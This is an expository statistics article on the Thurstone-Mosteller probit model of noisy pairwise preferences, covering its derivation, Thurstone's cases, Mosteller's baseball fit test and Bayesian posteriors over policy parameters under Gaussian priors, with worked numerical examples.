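# The Thurstone-Mosteller probit model of noisy pairwise judgements, and the Bayesian posterior over policy parameters it yields

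## How a hidden utility difference becomes a noisy choice

The Thurstone-Mosteller model describes statistically how people choose which of two options they prefer. It is named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone and the statistician Frederick Mosteller, who published on it in 1927 and 1951 respectively. The model gives each option an unobserved number, its latent utility, and adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise because people do not always answer the same way twice. A researcher can estimate the utilities from many such answers. If the researcher also states beforehand how large the utilities are likely to be, Bayes' rule gives a probability distribution over them based on the answers.

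Suppose a simulated robot is learning to walk, and nobody can write down a formula for good walking. An engineer shows a viewer two clips, each a few seconds long. In clip A the robot moves briskly with a slight limp, and in clip B it is slower and more upright. The viewer picks A, and the engineer learns only that one bit. Christiano, Leike, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on comparisons of this kind, partly because people found comparing clips easier than scoring them.

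Each clip shows a trajectory, a short record of the robot's states (the positions and speeds of its limbs) and actions. The robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and the policy parameters, written θ, are the numbers that determine this rule. The viewer's reply is a pairwise judgement, a binary answer with no ties.

Because ties are not allowed, a viewer who can barely tell the clips apart must still name one, and sometimes she will name the one she likes less. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2024), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, use this forced choice to motivate a model in which errors are common when the options' utilities are close and rare when they are far apart.

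### From two utilities to one probability

Write u(A) and u(B) for the latent utilities of the two clips; higher means more preferred. At the moment of judging, the viewer's impression of clip A is u(A) + e_A, where e_A is Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ₀. Her impression of clip B is u(B) + e_B, with independent noise of the same size. She reports whichever impression is larger, so she picks A exactly when

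u(A) + e_A > u(B) + e_B

or, with the noise on one side and the utilities on the other,

e_B − e_A < u(A) − u(B).

The left side is the difference of two independent Gaussian variables, which is again Gaussian with mean zero. Subtracting one noise from the other does not make the result smaller on average. The variances add, giving 2σ₀², and the standard deviation of the difference is σ = √2·σ₀. Dividing both sides by σ leaves a standard normal variable on the left, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The chance that such a variable falls below a number z is, by definition, Φ(z), the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Therefore

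P(viewer picks A) = Φ((u(A) − u(B)) / σ).

This is the probit likelihood. The likelihood here is the probability of the viewer's answer, treated as a function of the unknown utilities, and statisticians call models built on Φ "probit" models. Ignatenko, Kondrashov and colleagues (2021) follow the same steps for a person choosing between two hearing-aid settings in *On Preference Learning Based on Sequential Bayesian Optimization with Pairwise Comparison*.

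The values of Φ below come from NIST's *Cumulative Distribution Function of the Standard Normal Distribution* and are rounded to three places. The last column gives how many of 1,000 answers would favour the option with the lower utility, or either one of the options when their utilities are equal.

| Utility difference, in units of σ | Probability of picking the better option | Contrary answers per 1,000 |
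|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 500 |
| 0.5 | 0.691 | 309 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 159 |
| 2 | 0.977 | 23 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 1 |

When the true utility difference is 0.5σ, nearly a third of the answers favour the worse option. Increasing the difference from 2σ to 3σ changes the probability of choosing the better option by only about two percentage points, so a few dozen answers are hardly enough to distinguish a large difference from a very large one.

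The noise σ sets how steeply the curve rises. When σ is very large, every answer is close to a coin toss. As σ shrinks towards zero, any difference in utility becomes many times larger than σ, and the curve turns into a step, so the viewer always picks the better clip. Benavoli and Azzimonti prove this limit, and note that practitioners often use the probit form even for people whose answers are perfectly consistent.

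The noise does not have to be Gaussian. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025) covers the same construction for other continuous noise distributions. Replacing Φ with the logistic function gives the Bradley-Terry model, as *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) describes.

### Where the √2 goes

Some papers use σ for the standard deviation of the noise on each option, and others use it for the noise on the difference between the two options. When the utility difference and σ are both 1, the first definition gives the noise on the difference a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.414, so the better option is chosen with probability Φ(1/1.414) = Φ(0.707) ≈ 0.76. Under the second definition, the probability is Φ(1) ≈ 0.84.

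Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, add noise to each option's utility, so they divide the utility difference by √2σ. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), on matching users with language models, does the same. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, instead add a single noise term to the comparison of two trajectories, so there is no √2. Papers from October 2026 still use both conventions. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fits utilities to a language model's choices with noise of standard deviation 1 on every item, while *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) adds noise of standard deviation 1 to a scaled difference. If that scale factor is 1, a utility gap of 1 gives the better option a 0.76 probability of being chosen in the first paper and 0.84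 in the second.

The noise can be defined either on each option or on the difference between them, and both conventions are valid. Here σ is the noise on the difference, so a per-option noise of σ₀ corresponds to σ = 1.414σ₀.

The options may also differ in how noisy they are, since a blurred clip might be harder to judge than a sharp one. The variances still add, so σ becomes √(σ_A² + σ_B²), the form that *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) gives for listening tests. With noise of 1 on clip A and 2 on clip B, σ is √5 ≈ 2.24, and a utility difference of 1 gives the better clip a probability of about 0.67 of being chosen. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) reserves the name "classical Thurstone–Mosteller" for the case of equal noise.

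### What the answers leave open

Only the difference u(A) − u(B) enters the formula, so adding 100 to the utility of every clip changes no probability, and no number of answers can reveal whether the engineer has added it. SAS's manual for choice models, *The BCHOICE Procedure*, lists this "location shift" as one of two identification problems, meaning cases where different parameter values predict the same data. The other is scale. Utilities of 3 and 1 with σ = 2 give the same probability, Φ(1), as utilities of 30 and 10 with σ = 20.

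The analyst must therefore fix one scale by convention. Analysts usually set σ to 1 and measure utility in units of noise, but they could equally fix the spread of the utilities and estimate σ. Readers need to know which scale was fixed to interpret a utility of 1.7.

Within those limits, a viewer's mistakes make her answers more informative. If she never erred, we could learn only the order of the clips from her answers. Any stretching of the utilities that kept the order would explain her behaviour equally well, so we couldn't tell whether A was slightly or vastly better than B. When she does err, we can also estimate how far apart the utilities are. If she picks A over B in 84 of 100 independent showings, the natural estimate is that their utilities differ by about one σ. This assumes Gaussian noise, and under a different noise distribution 84 per cent would correspond to a different distance.

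### From many answers to a posterior

So far each clip has had its own separate utility. To learn a policy, the engineer needs to make the utilities depend on θ, and there are two common ways to do this.

Utility can be a function of θ directly. The engineer might score a clip as θ₁ × speed + θ₂ × uprightness, where θ₁ and θ₂ are weights on features of the clip. Strictly speaking, these weights are parameters of the utility rather than the policy. The engineer derives the policy afterwards by searching for behaviour that scores well.

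Alternatively, θ can be the policy parameters themselves, with utility depending on how a policy with those parameters behaves. Wilson and colleagues do this by computing, for a candidate θ, the expected distance between the clip and the trajectories that the policy would produce from the clip's starting state. A smaller distance means a higher utility. The viewer's answer then provides evidence about θ without anyone having to name features of good walking.

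Either way, call the clip that the viewer chose in comparison i the winner and the other one the loser, and define

zᵢ = (u(winnerᵢ; θ) − u(loserᵢ; θ)) / σ.

If the answers are independent given θ, the probability of the data set D is the product of their probabilities, Φ(z₁) × Φ(z₂) × … × Φ(zₙ). This product is high when θ gives the winners much higher utility than the losers, and low when θ ranks several pairs opposite to the answers. It is never zero, because noise can produce either answer for any pair.

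The noise may not be independent across comparisons. A viewer might watch clip A once, misjudge it, and carry the same impression into a comparison with B and then another with C. If all three clips have equal utility, fresh noise in each comparison gives A a 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 chance of winning both. With one fixed impression per clip, A wins both whenever its impression is the highest of the three, which has probability 1/3. Benavoli and Azzimonti simulated 80 comparisons among 16 room temperatures, with a fixed noise value for each temperature. The model that multiplied probabilities as though the noise were fresh fitted the noise as if it were preference, and was overconfident.

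The product above assumes that one set of utilities underlies all the answers, so pooling people with different preferences causes a separate problem. If half the viewers prefer A by 3σ and half prefer B by 3σ, the pooled answers split evenly, just as they would if everyone were indifferent.

The remaining ingredient is the prior, the belief about θ before any answers. A zero-mean Gaussian prior takes each parameter to be normally distributed around zero with standard deviation τ, independently of the others. A small τ is a strong prior, because it leaves little probability for parameters far from zero. Bayes' rule multiplies prior and likelihood to give the posterior, the distribution over θ after the answers:

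p(θ | D) = p(θ) × Φ(z₁) × Φ(z₂) × … × Φ(zₙ) / p(D).

The divisor p(D) does not depend on θ; it only rescales the result so that the total probability is one.

Taking logarithms shows what the prior does. The Gaussian density for a single parameter is proportional to exp(−θ²/(2τ²)), and the logarithm turns products into sums:

ln p(θ | D) = Σᵢ ln Φ(zᵢ) − Σⱼ θⱼ²/(2τ²) + constant.

The sum over answers i measures how well θ fits the data. The sum over parameters j penalizes large values, with a penalty of θⱼ²/(2τ²) for each parameter. Statisticians had long used this "ridge penalty" to keep estimates from becoming extreme, which is why Wilson and colleagues call the prior a ridge prior. The Stanford course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* states the equivalence using a penalty weight λ, which equals 1/τ².

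The penalty is in the same units as the data fit, so we can work out how many answers it takes to outweigh it. Suppose utility is a single feature weighted by θ. At θ = 0 every comparison is a coin toss, and each answer contributes ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69 to the fit. No answer can contribute more than ln 1 = 0, so moving θ away from zero gains at most 0.69 per answer. With τ = 1, the penalty at θ = 2 is 2²/2 = 2, so θ = 2 needs at least three answers to have a higher posterior density than θ = 0. With τ = 0.5, the penalty is 8 and the minimum is twelve answers. With τ = 2, the penalty is 0.5, and one answer could outweigh it if the comparison is lopsided enough.

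The effect of the prior also depends on the arbitrary scale of utility. Doubling every utility and σ changes no likelihood, but it changes the posterior unless τ doubles too. Ignatenko and colleagues warn that rescaling the model may require rescaling its priors. A useful measure of prior strength therefore can't depend on the units of utility. If two clips differ by x in the feature that a parameter weighs, their utility difference is θx, and before any answers its standard deviation is τ|x|. Dividing by the noise gives the prior-to-noise ratio s = τ|x|/σ. If the clips differ by 0.5 metres per second in speed, τ = 2 and σ = 1, the ratio is 1, so the engineer expects typical preferences to be about as large as the viewer's noise.

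The arbitrary origin causes less trouble. Adding the same constant to every utility doesn't change the fit to the data, but if each option has its own utility with the same independent zero-mean prior, the prior penalty is smallest when the constant makes the utilities average zero.

The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the value of θ with the highest posterior density. Chu and Ghahramani proved that finding it is a convex problem when the unknowns are the utilities themselves, so a search cannot get stuck on a lower peak. The problem is also convex when utility is a weighted sum of features, but it may not be when θ affects utility through a policy's behaviour, since quite different parameters may produce similar walking.

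The MAP estimate is a single point, so it doesn't show how far θ could move before the answers became implausible. The full posterior does, but it is harder to compute. Multiplying a Gaussian prior by factors of Φ does not give another Gaussian, even when σ and τ are known, as *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) notes for the same likelihood. With many parameters, researchers either draw random samples from the posterior or approximate it by a Gaussian centred on the MAP estimate. With a single parameter, a computer can evaluate the product at closely spaced values of θ and divide by the total.

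## Thurstone and Mosteller: measuring judgements without a prior

Thurstone arrived at the model through teaching. At the University of Chicago he taught psychophysics, the study of how physical quantities relate to what people perceive, and the usual classroom exercise was to ask which of two weights felt heavier. In *The Measurement of Value*, he recalled that he found it more interesting to ask which of two offences was more serious, or which of two nationalities a student would rather associate with. He tabulated the proportion of students who chose each option over each of the others, then asked whether some theory could reproduce the whole table, so that he could work out a few missing entries from the rest. A regression of one column on another would have filled the gaps, but he thought it would explain nothing, and it took him many months to find an equation that did better.

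### The law and its five cases

Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* introduced the equation in 1927. He called whatever happens inside a person who perceives an item a "discriminal process", and declined to say whether it was mental or neural. The same item can produce different processes on different occasions. The most common one marks the item's place on the scale, which is its latent utility. The standard deviation around that place is the item's "discriminal dispersion", the noise on a single option. Handwriting in an unfamiliar script might have a large dispersion because readers are unsure how to judge it.

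For two items A and B with dispersions σ_A and σ_B, the law is

u(A) − u(B) = z × √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B).

Here z is the normal deviate of the observed proportion, the number for which Φ(z) equals the share of judgements favouring A. A share of 0.841 gives z = 1. The square root is the noise σ on the difference, now with a term for r, the correlation between the two items' noise within one judgement. A generous mood raises a judge's opinion of both specimens and makes r positive. Contrast makes r negative, since a fine specimen can make the one beside it look worse. With both dispersions at 1 and z = 1, the utilities differ by 1.41 if r is zero, 1 if r is 0.5 and 1.73 if r is −0.5.

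If each pair has its own r, there are always more unknowns than proportions to estimate them from. Thurstone therefore listed five cases, each simpler than the last.

| Case | Assumption added | u(A) − u(B) |
|---|---|---|
| I | One person judges each pair many times; r is the same for all pairs | z√(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B) |
| II | A group judges, each member seeing each pair once | as in Case I |
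| III | r = 0 | z√(σ_A² + σ_B²) |
| IV | The dispersions are not very different | 0.707z(σ_A + σ_B) |
| V | All dispersions equal σ₀ | 1.414zσ₀ |

Case I needs at least five items, which give ten proportions for nine unknowns. Case III needs at least four. Case IV replaces the square root with a sum, which made hand calculation much easier and loses little accuracy. For dispersions of 1 and 1.5, the result is about 2 per cent too small. Case V is the classical Thurstone-Mosteller model.

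Thurstone thought Case V suitable for rough work but warned against assuming equal dispersions without a test. His *Equally Often Noticed Differences* shows how that assumption can lead to errors. Suppose three handwriting specimens have dispersions of 1, 1.5 and 2.25, with the second specimen 1 unit above the first and the third 1.5 units above the second. In both comparisons, 71 per cent of judges prefer the higher specimen, so Case V gives the two gaps the same size, although the second is 50 per cent larger.

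### A bell curve by definition

Nobody can observe the psychological scale except through judgements, so Thurstone defined it as the spacing that makes an item's discriminal processes normally distributed. He therefore said that he was not assuming a normal distribution. Such a scale always exists for one item, since stretching the scale in the right places makes any continuous distribution normal. But the same stretching may not work for a second item, so the definition has some empirical content. If the distance between two items depends on which third item serves as the standard, no single scale makes them all normal.

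In another 1927 paper, Thurstone, in *Psychophysical Analysis*, called normality an assumption open to experimental check, which sounds like a contradiction but mostly isn't. It is a definition for the first item and a claim about the rest. His check used two standards, A and B. Compare every other item k with each of them, turn the proportions into deviates, and plot the deviates against A on one axis and those against B on the other. Under Case V,

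z(k over A) = z(k over B) + (u(B) − u(A)) / (√2·σ₀),

so the points should lie on a straight line with a slope of one. Thurstone took straightness as proof of normality and a slope of one as proof of equal dispersions.

"Proof" was too strong a word, because the check can rule out only noise distributions very unlike the normal. Thurstone expected rectangular noise, for example, to fail badly. The check is unlikely to distinguish the normal curve from a similar one, such as the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model. When their scales are matched, the two curves always differ by less than one percentage point, while a proportion near one half from 266 judges has a standard error of about three points. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) describes fits of the Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models as usually very similar.

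Thurstone could define the scale so that the noise was normal when one person judged repeatedly, but he conceded that normality was an assumption for a group whose members each judged a pair once. He considered it safe only if prejudices for or against some feature of the specimens did not split the group. He later became more doubtful, and wrote in a review of his work that one can hardly expect liking for oysters or artichokes to be normally distributed across people. By then he preferred to assume only that each person's repeated judgements varied normally, and to find out from the data whether the group's tastes were normal, skewed or two-humped.

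### Checking the fit without a formal test

In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, Thurstone gave 266 students all 171 pairs from a list of 19 offences and asked them to underline the more serious one in each pair, guessing if necessary. He estimated a utility and a dispersion for every offence and compared the predicted proportions with the observed ones. Seduction had a utility of 2.273 and a dispersion of 0.438, and forgery 1.562 and 0.613. The deviate is 0.711/√(0.438² + 0.613²) = 0.94, which predicts that 83 per cent would call seduction worse, and 82 per cent did. Some other predictions missed by 6 or 7 points and a few by 8 or 9, which Thurstone considered as close as could be expected with 266 judges. But he had estimated the utilities from the same proportions, so this was an easier test than his original one, which was to reconstruct missing entries.

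A second study asked 250 Chicago high-school pupils to choose between 13 nationalities and other groups. In *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, Thurstone found that the plotted lines did not have slopes of one. Case V's predictions differed from the observed proportions by 3.55 percentage points on average, and those of Case III, which gives each group its own dispersion, by 2.49. The improvement corresponded to a real difference in the data, since Case V fitted worst for the group towards which the pupils' attitudes varied most. But Case III also had twelve more adjustable parameters, so it should have fitted somewhat better anyway. Thurstone had no rule for deciding how large a discrepancy was too large.

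### Mosteller's three papers

Mosteller, then at Harvard, supplied such a rule in 1951, in the last of three short papers on Case V. The first, *Remarks on the Method of Paired Comparisons* (Mosteller, 1951), relaxed the requirement that the noise on different items be uncorrelated. If every pair has the same correlation r, the noise on each difference has variance 2σ₀²(1 − r). This variance is the same for every pair, so the arbitrary unit of the scale absorbs it. This makes Case V much easier to believe. Mosteller could readily imagine attitude questions with correlations of 0.34, 0.38 and 0.42, but not a set with no correlations.

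The same paper justified the usual way of computing utilities. Deviates from real data are not consistent with each other: the deviate for A over B plus the deviate for B over C rarely equals the deviate for A over C. Mosteller looked for the utilities that make the sum of

(z(A over B) − (u(A) − u(B)))²

over all pairs as small as possible, with the noise on a difference as the unit. The solution is to average each item's deviates against all the items, counting zero for itself. Thurstone had already been doing this, and it turned out to be a least-squares fit.

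In the second paper Mosteller showed that if one item has an unusual dispersion and the analyst uses Case V anyway, only that item can be misplaced, and the others keep their proper spacing. Extra noise moves the item's proportions towards one half. Suppose one of eight items belongs 1 unit above the average, and the noise in its comparisons is twice the normal amount. Averaging the deviates then puts it only half a unit above. If the item belongs in the middle, the errors from its comparisons with higher and lower items cancel, so it lands in the right place and an analyst looking at the scale would have no reason to suspect that its dispersion is unusual.

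### The 1948 American League

The third paper introduced a test of fit and tried it on baseball. Mosteller treated the eight American League clubs of 1948 as the items and each game as a judgement of which club was better that day. Each pair of clubs had played about 22 games. The calculation for the Cleveland and Chicago clubs looks like this:

| Opponent | Cleveland's share of wins | Deviate | Chicago's share of wins | Deviate |
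|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland | – | 0 | 0.273 | −0.604 |
| Boston | 0.522 | 0.055 | 0.364 | −0.348 |
| New York | 0.455 | −0.113 | 0.273 | −0.604 |
| Philadelphia | 0.727 | 0.604 | 0.273 | −0.604 |
| Detroit | 0.591 | 0.230 | 0.364 | −0.348 |
| St. Louis | 0.636 | 0.348 | 0.381 | −0.303 |
| Washington | 0.727 | 0.604 | 0.429 | −0.179 |
| Chicago | 0.727 | 0.604 | – | 0 |
| Sum | | 2.332 | | −2.990 |
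| Utility (sum ÷ 8) | | 0.2915 | | −0.3738 |

The utilities differ by 0.6653, and Φ(0.6653) = 0.747, so the model predicts that Cleveland would win about 16.4 of 22 games against Chicago, and it won 16. The model fits Cleveland's games against Philadelphia less well. Philadelphia's utility was 0.1146, which gives Cleveland 12.5 expected wins, but Cleveland won 16.

A proportion near one half varies more by chance than one near 0 or 1, and the test must allow for this when combining the discrepancies. Mosteller therefore converted each proportion p into an angle, the arcsine of √p, whose variance over n games is about 821/n in squared degrees whatever the true proportion. For Cleveland and Chicago, the fitted angle is 59.80 degrees and the observed angle is 58.50 degrees. The squared difference, 1.69, is divided by 821/22 = 37.32 and adds 0.05 to the test statistic. Cleveland and Philadelphia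 add 2.41. The largest contribution, 3.29, comes from Philadelphia's 18 wins over St. Louis, where the model predicted about 14.

The total over all 28 pairs is 14.78. Fitting the clubs' utilities uses seven of the 28 degrees of freedom (the eighth utility is set by the arbitrary choice of origin), so the total should average 21 if the model is right. The probability of a total of at least 14.78 is then between 0.80 and 0.90, so most seasons generated by the model would fit it worse than this one did.

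Mosteller had the same impression from other baseball data, that the agreement was usually too good, and he suspected home advantage was the reason. If a club wins a quarter of its away games and three quarters of its home games against some rival, its number of wins over n games has variance 3n/16, whereas n games at even odds would give n/4. The test assumes the larger variance, so a model can appear to fit well because it omits a real effect.

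### How much a good fit proves

Mosteller also calculated how often the test would reject a false model, for three items of nearly equal utility. With 48 judgements per pair, if one true proportion is 0.125 away from the value the other two imply, the test rejects the model only 16 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent when the model is true. By the same formula, detecting this deviation half the time would take about 184 judgements per pair. With 22 per pair, as in the baseball data, the deviation would have to be about 0.18 for the test to reject the model even 16 per cent of the time. More items give the test more data, but the baseball result still supports Case V much less strongly than a P of 0.80 to 0.90 might suggest.

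The test is best at detecting items that do not lie on a single scale, for example when A usually beats B and B usually beats C, but A does not usually beat C. It sometimes detects unequal dispersions. Mosteller expected it to be very poor at detecting non-normal noise. This did not worry him because he regarded normality, on which Thurstone had built the scale, as little more than a computational device.

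Bock (1958), in *Remarks on the Test of Significance for the Method of Paired Comparisons*, found a more serious weakness in Mosteller's test. It accepts Case V too readily because it treats the sampling errors in the proportions as independent. In most experiments these errors are correlated, because the same people judge every pair and their preferences differ. If a sample happens to include too many people who like item A, all of A's proportions rise together. A's fitted utility rises with them, which absorbs most of the error and leaves little discrepancy for the test to detect. Bock set bounds on this effect that make the test usable in some cases. The review *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) also questions the independence assumption whenever each judge makes all the comparisons.

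Larger data sets and a stricter procedure can reject the model. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* estimates the utilities from half of the data and measures the discrepancy between the model and the other half. In people's comparisons of chatbot answers, a Thurstone model fitted well for the nine chatbots with the most data. With 21 chatbots, the discrepancy exceeded the rejection threshold in about 60 per cent of the random splits. The data included the order of the answers, but Case V does not include an order effect, so a habit of favouring the first answer would count against the model, as would any failure of the single-scale assumption.

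### Proportions near 0 and 1

The method's most serious practical problem came from pairs on which the judges were nearly unanimous. Among 100 judgements, a change from 50 to 51 in favour of an item moves the deviate by 0.025, while a change from 98 to 99 moves it by 0.27, eleven times as much. A single careless answer on such a pair can therefore shift an item's average noticeably. If all 100 judgements favour the same item, the deviate is infinite and the average is meaningless.

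Thurstone knew that extreme proportions were less reliable and proposed giving them less weight. With equal numbers of judgements, a proportion of 0.99 would get about a ninth of the weight of a proportion of 0.55. Mosteller called the computations for such methods "unmercifully extensive". Analysts usually took the cruder approach of excluding deviates beyond about ±2.0, which correspond to proportions above 0.977 or below 0.023, and computing the distance between neighbouring items from the remaining entries. Trynes (1993) had 78 people in New Zealand compare ten crimes, from murder to cannabis possession, and found so many proportions beyond these limits that the analysis had to use a version of Case V for incomplete data.

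Discarding the entries removes the pairs on which people agreed most strongly. Tsukida and Gupta (2011), in *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data*, objected that this ignores important information. Another common fix is to give the losing side half a vote, so that 22 wins out of 22 become 21.5, with a deviate of about 2.0. Tsukida and Gupta preferred maximum likelihood, which chooses the utilities that make the observed answers most probable and doesn't require a deviate for each pair. It gives a unanimous pair finite estimates if other comparisons limit the gap between the two items, but an item that wins every comparison still gets an infinite estimate.

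They also suggested a Gaussian prior on the utilities, which penalises large values and so keeps that estimate finite too, without discarding any answers. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) reports that a prior that kept distances finite was important in its experiments.

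## One parameter and ten answers: the posterior worked out exactly

A Gaussian prior keeps an estimate finite even when every answer agrees, but the estimate then depends on the prior's width. This is easiest to see in a model with one parameter, where most results have exact formulas.

Suppose the engineer scores a clip as θ × speed, and clip A is faster than clip B by x. The utility difference is xθ, so a viewer picks A with probability Φ(xθ/σ). The prior on θ is normal with mean zero and standard deviation τ. In the examples x/σ = 1, so the prior-to-noise ratio s equals τ. We compare a strong prior (τ = 0.3), a middling one (τ = 1) and a weak one (τ = 3).

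### After one answer

The viewer picks A. The prior treats positive and negative values of θ alike, so the chance of this answer was 1/2, and Bayes' rule gives

p(θ | A) = 2 × (prior density at θ) × Φ(xθ/σ).

The factor 2Φ(xθ/σ) is 1 at θ = 0 and approaches 2 for large positive θ and 0 for large negative θ. Multiplying the bell curve by this factor gives a skew-normal distribution, which has one tail longer than the other. Because Φ(z) + Φ(−z) = 1, the density gained at any positive θ equals the density lost at −θ. A single answer therefore changes the engineer's belief about the sign of θ but not her belief about its size.

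To find the posterior mean, we can use a property of the normal prior: the average of θ × g(θ) equals τ² times the average slope of g. Here g is 2Φ(xθ/σ), and its average slope is 2(x/σ)/√(2π(1 + s²)). Multiplying by τ² gives

mean of θ = τ × √(2/π) × s/√(1 + s²),

with a minus sign if the viewer picks B. As s grows, the mean approaches 0.80τ, which is the mean of the prior with its negative half folded over onto the positive side.

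The chance that a second showing produces the same answer also has a formula. The viewer picks A whenever her impression difference, xθ plus noise, is positive. Two showings share the same xθ but have fresh noise, so before any answers their impression differences have correlation s²/(1 + s²). Two zero-mean normal variables with correlation ρ are both positive with probability 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π). Dividing by the 1/2 chance of the first answer gives

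P(A again) = 1/2 + arcsin(s²/(1 + s²))/π.

| τ (= s) | Mean of θ after one A | Standard deviation of θ | Chance of A again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 2.27 | 1.96 | 0.86 |

The same answer gives a mean 33 times as large under the weak prior as under the strong one. Nearly all of that difference comes from the priors, because one answer contains no information about the size of θ.

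Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, give a more general formula that allows a Gaussian belief with any mean. If the belief about θ has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, an answer of A raises the mean by 0.29, while an answer of B lowers it by 0.92, because B is more surprising. They use the formula to choose which pair to show next. The formula is exact for only one answer, because the updated belief is no longer Gaussian, so they approximate that belief with a Gaussian before looking ahead to the next answer.

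### The prior on the choice probability

It is hard to judge whether τ = 3 is reasonable by thinking about θ. It is easier to ask what τ implies about q = Φ(xθ/σ), the probability that the viewer picks A. Write z for xθ/σ, which under the prior is normal with standard deviation s. Changing variables from z to q divides its density by φ(z), the standard normal density, which leaves

density of q = (1/s) × exp((z²/2) × (1 − 1/s²)), where z = Φ⁻¹(q).

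When s = 1, the exponent is zero and the density is 1 everywhere, so every choice probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. When s is below 1, the density peaks at one half, with height 1/s. When s is above 1, the density is lowest at one half and rises without limit towards 0 and 1.

| s | Prior chance that q is between 0.4 and 0.6 | Prior chance that q is below 0.1 or above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
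| 0.3 | 60% | 0.002% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 7% | 67% |

An engineer who chooses a large τ to assume little about θ can end up assuming a lot about the viewer's choices. With s = 3, she assumes that the viewer would probably choose the same clip nearly every time, though she doesn't know which one.

### Eight of ten, and ten of ten

Now suppose the engineer shows the pair ten times, with fresh noise each time. In one data set the viewer picks A eight times, and in another she picks A all ten times.

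With s = 1, we can find the chance that the next answer is A without integration. In units where x/σ = 1, θ is a standard normal draw, and the viewer picks A when θ exceeds a noise term, which is another standard normal draw. After ten answers, θ and the ten noise terms are eleven draws from the same distribution. If she picks A eight times, θ ranks ninth from the bottom among the eleven. A new noise term is equally likely to fall into any of the twelve gaps around and between them, and nine of those gaps lie below θ, so the chance that the next answer is A is 9/12 = 0.75. If she picks A all ten times, θ is the largest of the eleven, and the chance is 11/12.

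Laplace's rule of succession gives the same values. If every choice probability was equally likely at the start, then after k answers of A out of n, the next answer is A with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). Tsukida and Gupta present a standard normal prior on the utility difference and a uniform prior on the choice probability separately, but the two are the same when σ = 1.

The estimate still depends on how the posterior is summarised. When all ten answers agree, Tsukida and Gupta convert the predicted probability of 11/12 back into a utility difference of Φ⁻¹(11/12) = 1.38. The posterior mean of θ is 1.59, the expected value of the largest of eleven standard normal draws. In their simulations with 25 judges, the posterior mean worked better than the converted probability when the true difference was large, and sometimes worse when it was small.

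For other values of s, the symmetry between θ and the noise no longer holds, and the posterior requires numerical integration. The last row of the table is for maximum likelihood, which uses no prior.

| | 8 of 10: mean of θ | 8 of 10: chance of A next | 10 of 10: mean of θ | 10 of 10: chance of A next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.607 | 0.48 | 0.678 |
| s = 1 | 0.73 | 0.750 | 1.59 | 0.917 |
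| s = 3 | 0.86 | 0.784 | 3.37 | 0.982 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.84 | 0.800 | infinite | 1 |

With eight of ten, widening the prior from s = 1 to s = 3 changes the mean only from 0.73 to 0.86. The two contrary answers make very large values of θ implausible, so the prior has little left to do. (The mean of 0.86 is slightly above the maximum likelihood estimate, yet the predicted probability is lower than 0.800. Φ flattens as θ rises, so the values of θ above the mean add less to the average probability than the values below it take away.)

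With ten of ten, the same widening of the prior more than doubles the posterior mean. The likelihood is Φ(θ)¹⁰, which is 0.79 at θ = 2, 0.987 at θ = 3 and 0.9997 at θ = 4. It keeps rising with θ, so no finite θ maximizes it, and above 3 it is so flat that the data hardly help to distinguish one value from another. Only the prior limits θ from above. With τ = 30 the posterior mean would be about 25, a number determined mostly by the choice of τ.

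Unanimous answers also bias the estimated distances between options. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* reports 1,000 simulated experiments with known true distances. Maximum likelihood overestimated the distances because unanimous answers pushed options apart, while discarding the unanimous pairs led to underestimates. A prior on distances, built from the other comparisons in the experiment, reduced the bias.

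Another approach is to use a Jeffreys prior, whose shape follows from the likelihood, so there is no τ to choose. Aslam, Gilani and colleagues (2012) did this in *Statistical Analysis of the TM–Model via Bayesian Approach* for three treatments, with 30 simulated comparisons per pair. For a single pair, the prior amounts to half an answer for each option, so ten of ten would give 10.5/11 = 0.955. For three treatments it has no closed form, so they integrated numerically.

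### How many answers the prior is worth

A prior that holds θ near zero acts somewhat like a set of earlier answers that were evenly split. To count them, we can compare the precision of the prior, 1/τ², with the information in one answer. Fisher information measures how sharply an answer's probability responds to θ, relative to the randomness of the answer. For a yes-or-no answer with probability q it is

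(slope of q in θ)² / (q(1 − q)).

On an evenly matched pair, q = 1/2 and the slope is (x/σ)/√(2π). The information is therefore (x²/σ²)/(2π) divided by 1/4, or (2/π)x²/σ². Dividing the prior's precision by this gives

answers the prior is worth = π/(2s²) ≈ 1.57/s².

That is about 17 answers at s = 0.3, between one and two at s = 1, and less than a fifth of an answer at s = 3.

This count is accurate for the strong prior. Adding 17.45 imaginary answers, split evenly, to the eight of ten gives a predicted chance of A of (8 + 8.73)/(10 + 17.45) = 0.61, compared with the exact 0.607. For ten of ten, it gives 0.68, compared with the exact 0.678. The count is less accurate when the prior is weak and the answers are unanimous. At s = 3, it gives a 0.9 per cent chance of a contrary answer, half the exact 1.8 per cent.

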